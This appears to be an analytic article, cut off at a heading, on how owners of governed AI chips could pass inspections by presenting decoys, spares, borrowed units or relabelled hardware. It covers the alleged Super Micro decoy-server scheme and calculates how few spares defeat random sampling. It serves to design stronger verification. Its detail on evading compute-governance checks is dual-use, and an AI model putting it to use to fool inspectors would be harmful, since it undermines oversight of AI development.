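# Substituting decoy or spare chips to pass inspections of governed AI hardware

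## What does it mean to substitute a chip in an inspection?

In a chip substitution, the owner of AI hardware shows an inspector a different chip, board or server from the one the inspector asked to see, and claims it is the same one. The substitute may be a non-working replica or a working chip that nobody has tampered with. Either way, the inspector's findings do not apply to the requested unit, which may be running elsewhere with its safeguards disabled or may have left the country.

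AI hardware here means specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run large AI models. A *governed chip* is one subject to rules on its location, owner or use. Under many proposals, these chips would also have built-in safeguards to enforce the rules or record whether the owner follows them.

### Why governments would inspect AI chips

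Export control is the most immediate reason for inspecting AI chips. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A licence specifies where a chip may go, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a buyer can resell chips or add them to a larger cluster after they leave the exporter's control, and that shipping papers can be forged. One remedy they examine is sending inspectors to the data centre to compare the machines' serial numbers with those reported to BIS. They rate such visits as highly effective, but would reserve them for high-risk exports because of the cost.

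Limits on AI training give a second reason. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) observes that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to do so. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would occasionally log a trace of the model held in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and compare the logs with the developer's account of its training runs. Shavit calls the owner of the chips the "Prover" and the inspector the "Verifier".

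Under an international agreement on AI, the owner being inspected might be a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, plan for states willing to spend billions of dollars on defeating verification. They think a basic inspection regime could still start immediately if the political will existed, with countries declaring their data centres and chips and inspectors confirming that a random sample of the chips was present. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let a country keep using AI chips only under supervision, probably through some combination of in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and mechanisms on the chips.

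Inspections are needed even when a chip has its own safeguards, because the owner has the chip and may be able to defeat them. Shavit reports a general understanding among hardware security specialists that someone with unlimited physical access can undermine the mechanisms a chip uses to authenticate itself and block unapproved firmware. But he adds that most such attacks damage the chip physically, in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the maker has used tamper-evident packaging. For inspection to work, the chip therefore doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as an owner cannot break it without leaving traces. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for governance hardware.

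Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar view of a more ambitious design, which adds a secure processor beside the AI chip and a protective enclosure around it. They do not think anyone could at first assume the enclosure is perfectly tamper-proof against an owner with unrestricted access, so inspectors would probably have to check randomly selected devices for signs of tampering. This works only if inspectors examine the device that the owner tampered with, so an owner who cannot conceal the damage may try to keep that device from being inspected.

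### What counts as "the chip"

The word "chip" can refer to hardware at several levels. A fabrication plant makes many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, which a second plant cuts into *dies*. One or more dies go into a *package*, which protects them and provides the electrical contacts. The package sits on a *board* or *module*. A *server* holds several boards or modules, and a *rack* holds several servers.

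Each layer can have its own identifier, which does not necessarily identify the layers inside it. A sticker on a server's casing identifies only the casing, so a matching sticker does not establish which processors are inside. The sticker also stays in place when a technician replaces a board during ordinary maintenance. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia processors at a US supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. A mismatch between a server's label and its contents may therefore result from an innocent repair that nobody recorded.

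The same problem can arise within a single package that holds several small dies, called chiplets. A rogue chiplet might claim a valid identity, and a number printed on the outside of the package could not reveal this. *InterPUF* (2026) describes a design that first authenticates the wiring between the chiplets and then checks each chiplet's signature.

An identifier's *binding* is its link to the part it identifies. The binding is weak if someone can peel the identifier off and attach it to another part. It is stronger if the manufacturer has written the number into the silicon, for instance in write-once memory, but even then the number is bound to only one die. To account for processors, an inspector has to decide beforehand which hardware layer the rules cover and then read identifiers at that layer.

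### Identity, integrity and completeness

A finding that an owner has complied depends on three separate claims. *Identity* means that the chip being inspected is the one the inspector selected. *Integrity* means that the chip is unaltered. *Completeness* means that no declared chips are missing and the owner has no undeclared ones.

Technical proposals already tend to separate tests of a chip's identity from tests for tampering. Scher and Thiergart list checking chip identity and count as one mechanism and checking for tampering as another. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements that draws on controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also has separate items for the two. One covers inspecting components for tampering, using methods such as radiography, material analysis and electrical tests, and the other covers whether components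 are authentic.

The simplest test of identity is the *serial number*, which the inspector reads from the part or its software and compares with a list. Scher and Thiergart judge basic serial numbers "not adversarially robust", meaning they may not hold up against someone trying to cheat. In *attestation*, a device sends a cryptographic reply that shows it holds a secret key and reports the state of its firmware. A *physical fingerprint* is a measurable random feature left by manufacturing that is hard to reproduce in another part. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) notes that these fingerprints differ even between memory chips from the same wafer, but that someone has to record each chip's fingerprint before it goes on sale. The matter is less settled for AI chips, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the design of identifiers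 that are hard to fake as an unsolved problem.

Completeness depends on a *registry*, a record of each chip's identifier, owner, location and status from manufacture to destruction. The inspector compares the number and identities of the units found with those expected from the registry, which is called *reconciliation*. The history of nuclear inspection suggests that completeness deserves separate attention. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that an early system for verifying non-proliferation concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

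### How a clean chip can give a false result

Suppose an owner has declared eight chips, numbered 1 to 8, and has disabled the safeguards on chip 5. When an inspector picks chip 5 for examination, the owner presents a ninth, untouched chip with chip 5's number on it. The number matches the owner's declaration, so the inspector accepts that this is chip 5, examines it carefully, finds no sign of tampering and records chip 5 as compliant.

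The tamper test correctly found that the chip on the table is unaltered. The inspector can conclude that chip 5 is unaltered only if the chip on the table is chip 5, and it isn't. Better X-ray equipment would not fix this, because a more sensitive test would give the same result. Examining all eight chips one at a time would not help either if the owner can present the ninth whenever the inspector asks for number 5. The inspector would see eight unaltered chips with the eight expected numbers. For the same reason, random sampling gives less assurance than its arithmetic suggests.

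The substitution leaves one more chip than the eight declared, and the real chip 5 has to be somewhere. An inspector who could account for every chip on the premises might find it, unless the owner had moved it off site. Checking that all chips are accounted for can therefore reveal that one of them was misidentified, but only if the search extends to where the real chip is kept.

A substitute can conceal a missing chip as well as a tampered one. In Shavit's procedure, the inspector first checks the serial number, and takes a match to show that this is the chip selected for the sample and that the owner has not secretly resold it. If the owner has sold chip 5 abroad and a substitute passes this check, both conclusions are false.

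### Decoys, spares, borrowed units and moved identifiers

A *decoy* is a non-working replica, or a different product, that carries the markings of a declared unit. It can be cheap, and it may fool an inspector who only looks at labels. US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro used dummy servers in this way. Avellar and Grunewald, who discuss the case, advise inspectors to probe equipment to confirm that it works and to examine labels for tampering. A replica with no working electronics should fail the first check, but inspectors would need to look more closely to identify a different product that works.

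A *spare* is a genuine, working, untampered unit shown in place of another, like the ninth chip in the example. It therefore passes tests of function and of tampering. The owner has to keep a valuable chip available for show, but data centres have good reasons to hold some spares for repairs, so possessing one is not evidence of wrongdoing. It matters whether the registry covers spares as well as installed units, and what happens to units that fail. Aarne and Petrie suggest that failed devices should go to a trusted facility for destruction, which would stop an owner from recording a unit as failed and keeping it in reserve.

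A *borrowed* unit is also genuine, but it belongs to another site's declared stock and the owner is using it twice. For example, an owner might declare 100 chips at each of two data centres but have only 150 in total. If the inspections fall on different days, the owner can move 50 chips between the sites and show 100 at each. Both counts would match the declaration even though 50 chips are missing. Inspectors who read the serial numbers would notice the same chips appearing twice, unless the owner had changed the numbers. Counting the chips at both sites simultaneously would reveal the shortage even if the numbers had been changed.

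The last case is an identifier *moved to another part*. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish this, where someone strips the identifier from one chip and fixes it to another, from the use of replicas that bear the correct identifiers. A search for duplicates could find a copied number, because two parts may carry it, but it won't find a moved number, which still occurs only once, on the wrong part. An inspector then has to look for evidence in the binding between identifier and chip, such as a disturbed label or a printed number that disagrees with the one stored in the silicon.

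These cases can overlap. "Decoy" and "spare" describe the object the inspector is shown, while borrowing refers to where it came from and a moved identifier to how it got its false name. An owner might borrow a chip from another site and put a moved label on it, and an inspector looking for dead replicas would miss both the borrowing and the false label.

### Restoring the tampered chip

An owner may instead return the tampered chip to a compliant state before the inspector arrives. Shavit gives the example of an owner who delays installing the required firmware until shortly before an inspection. The inspector receives the chip they asked for, with the required firmware installed, so this isn't substitution.

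Better identity checks don't help against restoration, because the inspected chip is the right one. The inspector needs evidence of the chip's past condition, which may have been different from its condition at the inspection. Shavit suggests that chips might have to attest, at some earlier time, that the owner has updated their firmware. Aarne and Petrie propose that devices log when they were on and off, and that owners explain the gaps, since an owner might power a chip down to tamper with it.

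An owner can restore a chip's software to its approved version, but if Shavit is right about the damage that most hardware attacks cause, physical tampering is much harder to undo and gives the owner more reason to substitute another chip. Continuous video is one of the few measures that apply to both restoration and substitution. Scher and Thiergart suggest that cameras inside a data centre could help confirm that nobody is bringing in unauthorised substitutes or tampering with installed chips.

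## Has anyone shown inspectors substitute AI hardware?

US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors decoy servers twice in 2025 to hide that the real ones had gone to China. One of the men has pleaded guilty, a second denies the charges and the third has not appeared in court. In a separate case in Taiwan, prosecutors allege that a manager misled inspectors about a data centre, though not about the hardware in it.

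### The alleged scheme

The main official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, issued when the indictment was unsealed in Manhattan on 19 March 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York issued its own version, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, and stated in a footnote that every fact in it should be treated as an allegation.

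The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded the manufacturer, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer". The two releases refer only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Super Micro has acknowledged its link to the case. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company said it was not a defendant, that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and that it was cooperating with investigators.

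Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia ("Company-1") to order servers as if for its own use. The servers contained graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that most AI data centres run on, and US rules required a licence to send them to China. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a licence. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly produced false records naming Company-1 as the end user so that the manufacturer would approve the orders internally.

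According to the official releases, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, though news reports sometimes treat that figure as the value of the diverted servers. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but they give no total value for what reached China and no firm number of servers. An FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers" in one release and "significant quantities" in the other. The number of missing servers therefore can't be compared with the number of decoys, which prosecutors put in the thousands.

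### Two checks on the same warehouse stock

The first check was an audit in August 2025, when the manufacturer's export compliance team wanted to see the servers that Company-1 was supposedly storing. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had staged non-working replicas for the team to inspect, and their releases include photographs of some in a warehouse that Company-1 rented. The real servers had allegedly already left. The three weeks of heavy shipments that prosecutors describe had ended about three months before the audit.

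According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors also allege that a company auditor who should have been on site for a different visit was elsewhere, "entertaining himself" at Company-1's expense. If this is true, that visit required no convincing decoys.

The second check was by the US Department of Commerce, which wanted to inspect Company-1's purchases. The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, a Reuters report, dates the staging for this visit to December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Company-1's warehouse held some of the replicas used in the August audit. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and the Justice Department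 published stills from the footage.

Reuters, citing the indictment, reports that Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald, also citing the indictment, add that one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

Press accounts differ about the stickers. Gerut describes the relabelling before mentioning the Commerce visit, as if it had been done for the earlier audit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, workers took the serial numbers off the real servers. The official releases place the relabelling before the Commerce inspection and do not specify where the stickers came from. Their source matters because a search for duplicates could find a copied serial number but not one moved from a real server. Even a copied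 number would turn up only if the real server came to an inspector's attention.

It is also unclear how well the decoys worked. In their releases, prosecutors describe the second staging as an attempt to pass the Commerce inspection, but they do not state what the inspector concluded or report the result of the August audit. The reuse of the replicas suggests that the audit had not exposed them, but this is an inference. Prosecutors also do not say who operated the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage. A recording can expose a substitution only if someone on the inspector's side sees it, and here the footage may have served only as evidence afterwards.

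### What the checks tested

The official releases do not describe the procedure that the auditors or the Commerce officer followed, but it is possible to work out which tests a replica could pass.

A count checks whether any servers are missing, and a replica in the manufacturer's box can pass it if the inspector assumes that every box holds a server. The alleged use of thousands of replicas suggests that the defendants expected somebody to compare the number in the warehouse with the number sold. Once the replicas carried serial-number stickers, they could also pass an identity check that relied on the stickers, which did not identify any processors inside.

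Both inspectors were checking whether the servers had stayed with Company-1, not whether an owner had altered them. Even so, switching a server on, the simplest test of its condition, would have exposed a replica at once. Opening the casing might have done so too, depending on how much of the interior the replica reproduced.

Storage made such tests less likely. There is an innocent reason for a server supposedly waiting in a box to be switched off, and a switched-off chip cannot answer a cryptographic challenge. Avellar and Grunewald identify the same gap in a proposed method of locating chips, in which trusted servers estimate a chip's distance from how long it takes to reply. The method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it offers little help during shipping and warehousing, the stage at which the alleged deception took place. Avellar and Grunewald suggest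 using serial numbers as a first screen and then having a powered-on chip confirm its identity cryptographically, which would have required Company-1 to unpack and run at least some of its stock.

The alleged role of insiders is a separate weakness. The manufacturer ran the August audit of its own customer, and two of the people accused of deceiving the auditors held senior posts at the manufacturer. Examining the hardware better would not fully solve this, since insiders may know when an audit is coming and what the auditors will look at. The Commerce inspection was independent of the manufacturer, but it came about seven months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025, so it could have uncovered the loss of those servers but could not have prevented it.

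### The pleas and the state of the case

Liaw and Sun both initially pleaded not guilty, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. Sun changed his plea on 8 or 9 October 2026 (reports differ). He pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, The Straits Times reported. The first three match the March charges, and the obstruction count is new. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. The details of any cooperation are undisclosed. Tom's Hardware gives 8 September 2027 as his expected sentencing date.

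The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026, but coverage later that month mentioned no verdict. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* described the allegations as not established in court. Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, a Wall Street Journal article, still listed Liaw as pleading not guilty and Chang as not having appeared. The same article says Super Micro regards itself as a victim of the alleged scheme. In August, the company said a review led by independent directors had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew about it.

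Sun's plea makes the core of the prosecutors' account more credible, because they say he prepared the replicas. But he admitted only his own offences, so his plea does not establish whether Liaw or Chang is guilty, and it does not necessarily confirm every detail in the indictment.

### Taiwan and other smuggling cases

Taiwanese prosecutors allege a different kind of deception in the sale of 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 processors to a Taiwanese company, according to *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, a court report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. On 10 September 2025, Nvidia and Super Micro sent staff to examine the data centre where the buyer was supposed to install the servers. Prosecutors say a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch knew that the space the buyer was renting could not support 130 servers and that the buyer was presenting a price quotation as its lease. He allegedly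 concealed both facts, which led Nvidia's reviewers to believe the arrangements met the rules.

Nobody is accused of showing those reviewers a false server. The alleged lie was about the room, and it hid a clue that inspectors can use even without a list of serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that if a building could not house the chips that are supposed to be there, a violation has probably occurred. A site visit can test this only if the inspectors learn how much space, power and cooling the customer really has. According to 聯合新聞網, the alleged scheme was exposed through paperwork instead. Customs officials demanded an export permit for the last 56 servers, which were due to pass through Japan, and one of the accused was caught when he applied with false information.

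聯合新聞網 reports that eight people were charged, while ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro. A project manager at the company that provided the space denies the charges and compares the company's role to that of a landlord. As in the US case, prosecutors allege that an insider kept the seller's reviewers from getting the facts they needed. Such an insider would be a problem for any system that relies on manufacturers to check their own customers.

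Other US prosecutions involve false buyers and documents. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes three men who allegedly invented customers in Thailand. They tried to order 750 servers for $170 million, and 600 of these allegedly contained chips that needed a licence for China. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase. In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged that a sham property company was a front and that 400 Nvidia A100 processors reached China through Thailand and Malaysia. Gerut reports no dummy hardware in either case.

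Smugglers of this kind have to deceive the seller before the sale, but they need decoys only if someone inspects the warehouse after delivery. The number of known decoys therefore partly reflects how often such inspections happen. If inspections become routine, decoys could become more common.

### Missing servers and tampered chips

Prosecutors in these cases do not allege that any owner hid a tampered chip by showing inspectors a working spare. The accused had little reason to do so, because the rules they allegedly broke concern where chips go, and an inspector enforcing those rules would look for missing hardware. Owners would have a motive to hide tampering if the rules also required safeguards on the chip, but in September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald were still describing mandatory location verification as a proposal before Congress.

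Cost also gives a smuggler reason to use cheap replicas as decoys. Someone who has sold a warehouse full of servers needs a warehouse full of substitutes, and buying genuine servers would defeat the purpose of selling the originals. An owner who has tampered with chips still has them and may be running them. That owner needs substitutes only for the units that an inspector asks to examine, so a few genuine spares might be enough.

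The Super Micro case is therefore some evidence that people will stage false hardware for inspectors on a large scale when the profits justify it. It doesn't show how often people would use spares or how well inspectors would cope with them. Having few known cases would not be reassuring either, since an inspector who has been shown a working spare has no reason to investigate further.

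## Why does random sampling fail if the selected chip can be replaced?

Random sampling works because an owner who doesn't know which chips an inspector will pick cannot keep the tampered ones out of the sample. But if the owner can replace chips after the inspector has picked them, they can present the untampered chips in the sample and find substitutes for the rest. Since the sample is small, the owner needs few substitutes.

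Unless a source is named, the figures that follow are illustrative calculations and not published estimates.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose an owner has declared N chips and tampered with T of them, and an inspector picks n at random. If the inspector receives the chips picked, and the tamper test never misses, the probability of finding at least one tampered chip is

1 − C(N − T, n) / C(N, n)

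where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n chips from N. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no tampered chip. When the sample is a small part of the stock, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

1 − (1 − T/N)^n

If T of the N chips have been tampered with, each pick has a probability of 1 − T/N of being an untampered chip. The inspector finds nothing only if all n picks are untampered.

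The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans samples on the same principle. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes the agency's detection probability as the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. The agency uses its own approximation to set sample sizes. The paper found that the exact formula would require at most three fewer items in any case relevant to the agency's inspections, so the choice of formula matters little in practice.

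If an owner has tampered with 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one tampered chip. The chance is about the same whether the owner has 30,000 chips or 3 million, which makes sampling attractive for large data centres. However, a clean sample does not show that every chip is untampered. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) likewise says that sampling shipments can never prove a pest is absent, only that infestation is below some level, with a known confidence. The inspector therefore has to decide before sampling how many tampered chips would matter.

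The number of chips inspectors need to sample can be small compared with the stock. Baker considers a deliberately hard case in which 2.5 billion AI chips exist and a serious violation needs only 10,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting the violation.

Random sampling works well when the inspector can reliably identify each chip. If an owner has tampered with 2,000 of 10,000 chips and the inspector picks 50 at random, the chance of missing every tampered chip is 0.8^50, or about 0.0014% (one in 70,000), even though the inspector examines only one chip in 200.

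### How few spares it takes

Suppose the owner can replace selected chips unnoticed. On average, 10 of the 50 sampled chips are tampered, so the owner needs about 10 spares, though the number varies from sample to sample. Ten spares would be enough for about 58% of samples, 15 for about 97%, and 20 for more than 99.9%. An owner with 20 spares, which a facility of this size could plausibly keep for repairs, can therefore almost always show the inspector 50 clean chips.

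Even 20 may be an overestimate, because that figure is for an inspector who wants to see all 50 chips together. If the inspector examines chips one at a time and hands each back, a single spare might be enough, as in the earlier example with eight chips.

The smaller the sample, the fewer spares the owner needs. In the example, the inspector samples 0.5% of the stock, so the owner needs spares for only about 0.5% of the tampered chips. In general, a sample just large enough to give a 95% chance of detection contains about three tampered chips on average, and one just large enough for 99% contains between four and five. The owner needs one spare for each of them, and these averages barely depend on the size of the stock.

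A larger sample makes substitution harder. If the inspector asked to see 1,000 of the 10,000 chips at once, the owner would need to obtain and hide about 200 spares. But the inspector would then lose much of the savings from sampling.

An owner may not need any spares if the inspector accepts excuses for missing chips. Baker warns that a storage facility could always claim to have just shipped out the chips an inspector asks for, and suggests requiring facilities to hold chips for a minimum period. If the inspector simply picks another chip whenever one is unavailable, the owner can keep tampered chips out of the sample by declaring them unavailable. It is safer to treat an unavailable chip as a possible violation until the owner accounts for it.

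Random sampling is more exposed to substitution when inspectors don't fetch the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on about one in 1,000 finished devices during production, and calculate that this would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest checking a few randomly selected chips from the factory against the approved design. At a factory, inspectors could take devices straight from the production line, before any customer could swap them. But in Baker's scheme for data centres, inspectors name a random set of identifiers and the operator provides access to the corresponding chips.

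The random return requests proposed by Avellar and Grunewald leave even more to the owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security would pick serial numbers from a registry, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Meeting the short deadline is evidence that the delivered chip was already in the country, but the owner could send a local spare even if the requested chip were elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald recognise this risk and want the receiving staff trained to spot replicas and moved identifiers.

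### An identity check that catches some substitutes

In practice, an identity check may catch some substitutes and miss others. Suppose it catches each substitute with probability q, and the owner replaces every tampered chip the inspector picks. Each pick then exposes the owner with probability qT/N, and the chance of at least one exposure is about

1 − (1 − qT/N)^n

With q = 0.1, the sample of 50 chips has about a 64% chance of exposing the owner. Raising that to 99% takes a sample of about 228 chips, compared with 21 if chip identification were fully reliable. The table gives results for other values of q, still with 2,000 tampered chips out of 10,000.

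| Chance of catching each substitute (q) | Chance of exposing the owner with 50 samples | Samples needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 99.99% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 44 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 228 |
| 0.01 | 10% | about 2,300 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

A check that misses nine out of ten substitutes is still useful, because the owner has to get away with about ten substitutions and a single detection exposes the scheme. The resulting risk of exposure is 64%, which many owners would not accept. If the check misses 99 out of 100, the owner will usually get through a sample of 50.

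The owner could also present the tampered chip itself and hope that the tamper test misses it. An owner who knows how well both tests work will choose the option with the lower chance of being caught, and that lower chance replaces q in the formula. If the identity check catches 10% of substitutes, improving the tamper test from 90% to 99% doesn't change this owner's chance of being caught, so the inspector would do better to spend the money on the identity check.

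### When every check fails together

The formula assumes that the owner cannot influence the random selection and that the inspector's chance of catching one substitute does not depend on whether the others passed inspection. The second assumption is much harder to defend.

Another reason q could be 0.1 is that the inspector's method has a one in ten chance of working against the kind of substitute the owner is using, and catches either every substitute or none. Any single substitute still has a 10% chance of being caught, but the owner's overall risk is now about 10% with 50 samples and remains about 10% with 228, because if the method fails on one substitute, repeating it on others won't help.

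Identity checks seem likely to fail in this way. If one forged label fools an inspector, others made the same way probably will too, and an insider who warns the owner about an inspection compromises the whole visit. The IAEA's (1982) manual on the statistics of nuclear inspection distinguishes random errors from systematic errors, or biases. Repeating a measurement tends to average out random errors but not systematic ones, and an identity check that fails against every substitute has a systematic error.

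Adding a second method that fails for different reasons helps more than enlarging the sample. If the first method has a 10% chance of working against the owner's substitutes and an independent second method has a 50% chance, there is a 55% chance that at least one works. Baker proposes three layers of defence against tampering at declared sites: inspections of randomly chosen chips, video surveillance, and human sources such as interviews and tips. Substitution could defeat the inspections but would not necessarily defeat the other two.

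Similarities between substitutes can also help the inspector. Under the IAEA's sampling plans for nuclear material, inspectors compare the reported and measured values of each selected item and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* considers adding a test that combines the differences across a group of items, because this is better at detecting "bias defects", small falsifications that an item-by-item test can miss. An inspector of AI chips might likewise notice that ten chips out of 50 show unusually little wear, even if none of them would look suspicious alone.

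### Shavit's sampling formula

Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring AI training includes a more detailed sampling formula. His inspector is looking for any chip that has either taken part in a forbidden training run and logged a trace of it, or been tampered with to prevent the logging. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aLC)) × (1 − e^(−fm)))] × (m / L)

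The symbols have these meanings (Shavit writes T and T_m where L and m appear here, since T already stands for tampered chips):

- s is the number of chips inspected per monitoring period, and p is the desired probability of detection.
- C is the number of chips the owner has, and a is the number of arithmetic operations one chip can perform in a day.
- H is the number of operations above which a training run counts as large.
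- L is the length of the training run in days, and m is the length of the monitoring period in days.
- f is the average number of times a day that a chip logs a snapshot of the model in its memory.

The formula has the same structure as the simpler ones. H/(aL) is the smallest number of chips that could perform H operations in L days, and dividing it by C gives the share of the owner's chips involved, which corresponds to T/N. A chip used in the run is evidence only if it logged a snapshot during the monitoring period, which has probability 1 − e^(−fm). This term reduces the chance of detection in the same way as q. The last factor, m/L, lowers the number of inspections needed per period when a run spans several periods, because the inspector has a chance to catch it in each one.

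The guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations is not incriminating, because the owner could have stopped before reaching the limit.

Shavit uses the formula to estimate how many chips an inspector would need to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching various training runs within 30 days. He assumes that the owner uses Nvidia H100s and that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average. Training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would have taken about 3,640 days on one H100, or 30 days on about 121. If the owner has 100,000 chips, that is only 0.12% of them, so the inspector would need to examine about 2,000 a month (24,300 a year in the table).

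Another row covers "Chinchilla-280B", a projected model that would need about 30 times as much computation. Finishing that run in 30 days would take about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the same stock. The inspector would need only 771 inspections a year, because a run that uses more chips is easier to find.

These examples are now dated. Nvidia has since sold newer processors, such as the B300s in the Taiwanese case. The projected Chinchilla-280B run, at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, falls just below the 10^25 threshold at which the EU AI Act adds duties, and developers have since trained models well above that threshold. The method still works with current figures because the number of inspections depends mainly on the ratio between the size of the run and the total capacity of the owner's chips, so it stays the same if both grow tenfold. Shavit notes that catching a model of fixed capability gets harder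 over time, since faster chips and better algorithms let an owner train it with fewer chips.

Shavit also considers how an owner might try to avoid the sample. He calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long, because the inspector samples the chips more times during the run. Spreading the work over more chips for less time makes detection more likely. Several owners could each contribute a few chips to a joint run. To catch this, he proposes monitoring them all as if they were one owner, which would require many more inspections.

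In all of these cases, the owner changes which chips do the work but still hands over the chips the inspector selects. The formula does not account for substitutes. Shavit relies on the serial-number check to catch them, and notes that manufacturers often burn the number into the chip. If the owner could replace the chips used in the run and the inspector caught only one substitute in ten, the 771 inspections would rise to about 7,700. For the GPT-3 run, the number would reach about 243,000 a year, more than two inspections for every chip the owner has. Even those figures assume that each check fails independently of the others. Shavit lists an unchangeable burned-in identifier as a priority for chip designers, and his sampling results depend on their achieving it.

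## Can serial numbers and registries show that the right chip was presented?

Serial numbers and a registry can reveal contradictions in a chip's recorded history, such as one number turning up at two sites, but they cannot prove that the chip being inspected is the one in the records. If an owner puts a copied number on a substitute and hides the original, the number appears only once, at the expected site, and the records look like an honest owner's.

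### How firmly is a number attached to a chip?

Only glue holds a sticker in place, and a hair dryer was allegedly enough to move labels in the Super Micro case. A matching sticker is therefore weak evidence even of the casing's identity.

A mark printed or etched on the chip's package is harder to remove without leaving traces, and it stays with the processor when a technician moves a board to another server. But someone with suitable equipment could copy the mark onto another package.

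A number written into the die's write-once memory is the hardest of the three to separate from the chip, because changing it means altering the silicon. Shavit notes that such numbers can often be read both electronically and on the part itself. An inspector can compare the two readings, which would differ if someone had moved another chip's label onto a genuine chip.

Reading a serial number electronically also has weaknesses. The chip has to be switched on, and its number usually reaches the inspector through software on the owner's server. That software could report a different number. Some electronic numbers identify the board rather than the die, because the manufacturer stored them in a separate memory chip. The inspector needs to know where a number is stored and to read it with equipment the owner doesn't control.

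A serial number that nobody can alter can still be copied, because it is not secret. It may appear on invoices, packing lists and inspection reports, and any device that can display text can display it. This supports Scher and Thiergart's judgement that basic serial numbers do not withstand an adversary. They suggest securing a chip's identity with a private key or a physical fingerprint instead. They see no major technical obstacle and estimate that this would take one to three years, but they have low confidence in most of their estimates and are unsure whether the versions in existing chips would resist attack.

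A smuggler with less money than the states that Scher and Thiergart plan for may still have trouble forging thousands of serial numbers convincingly. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible.

### One chip's life in a registry

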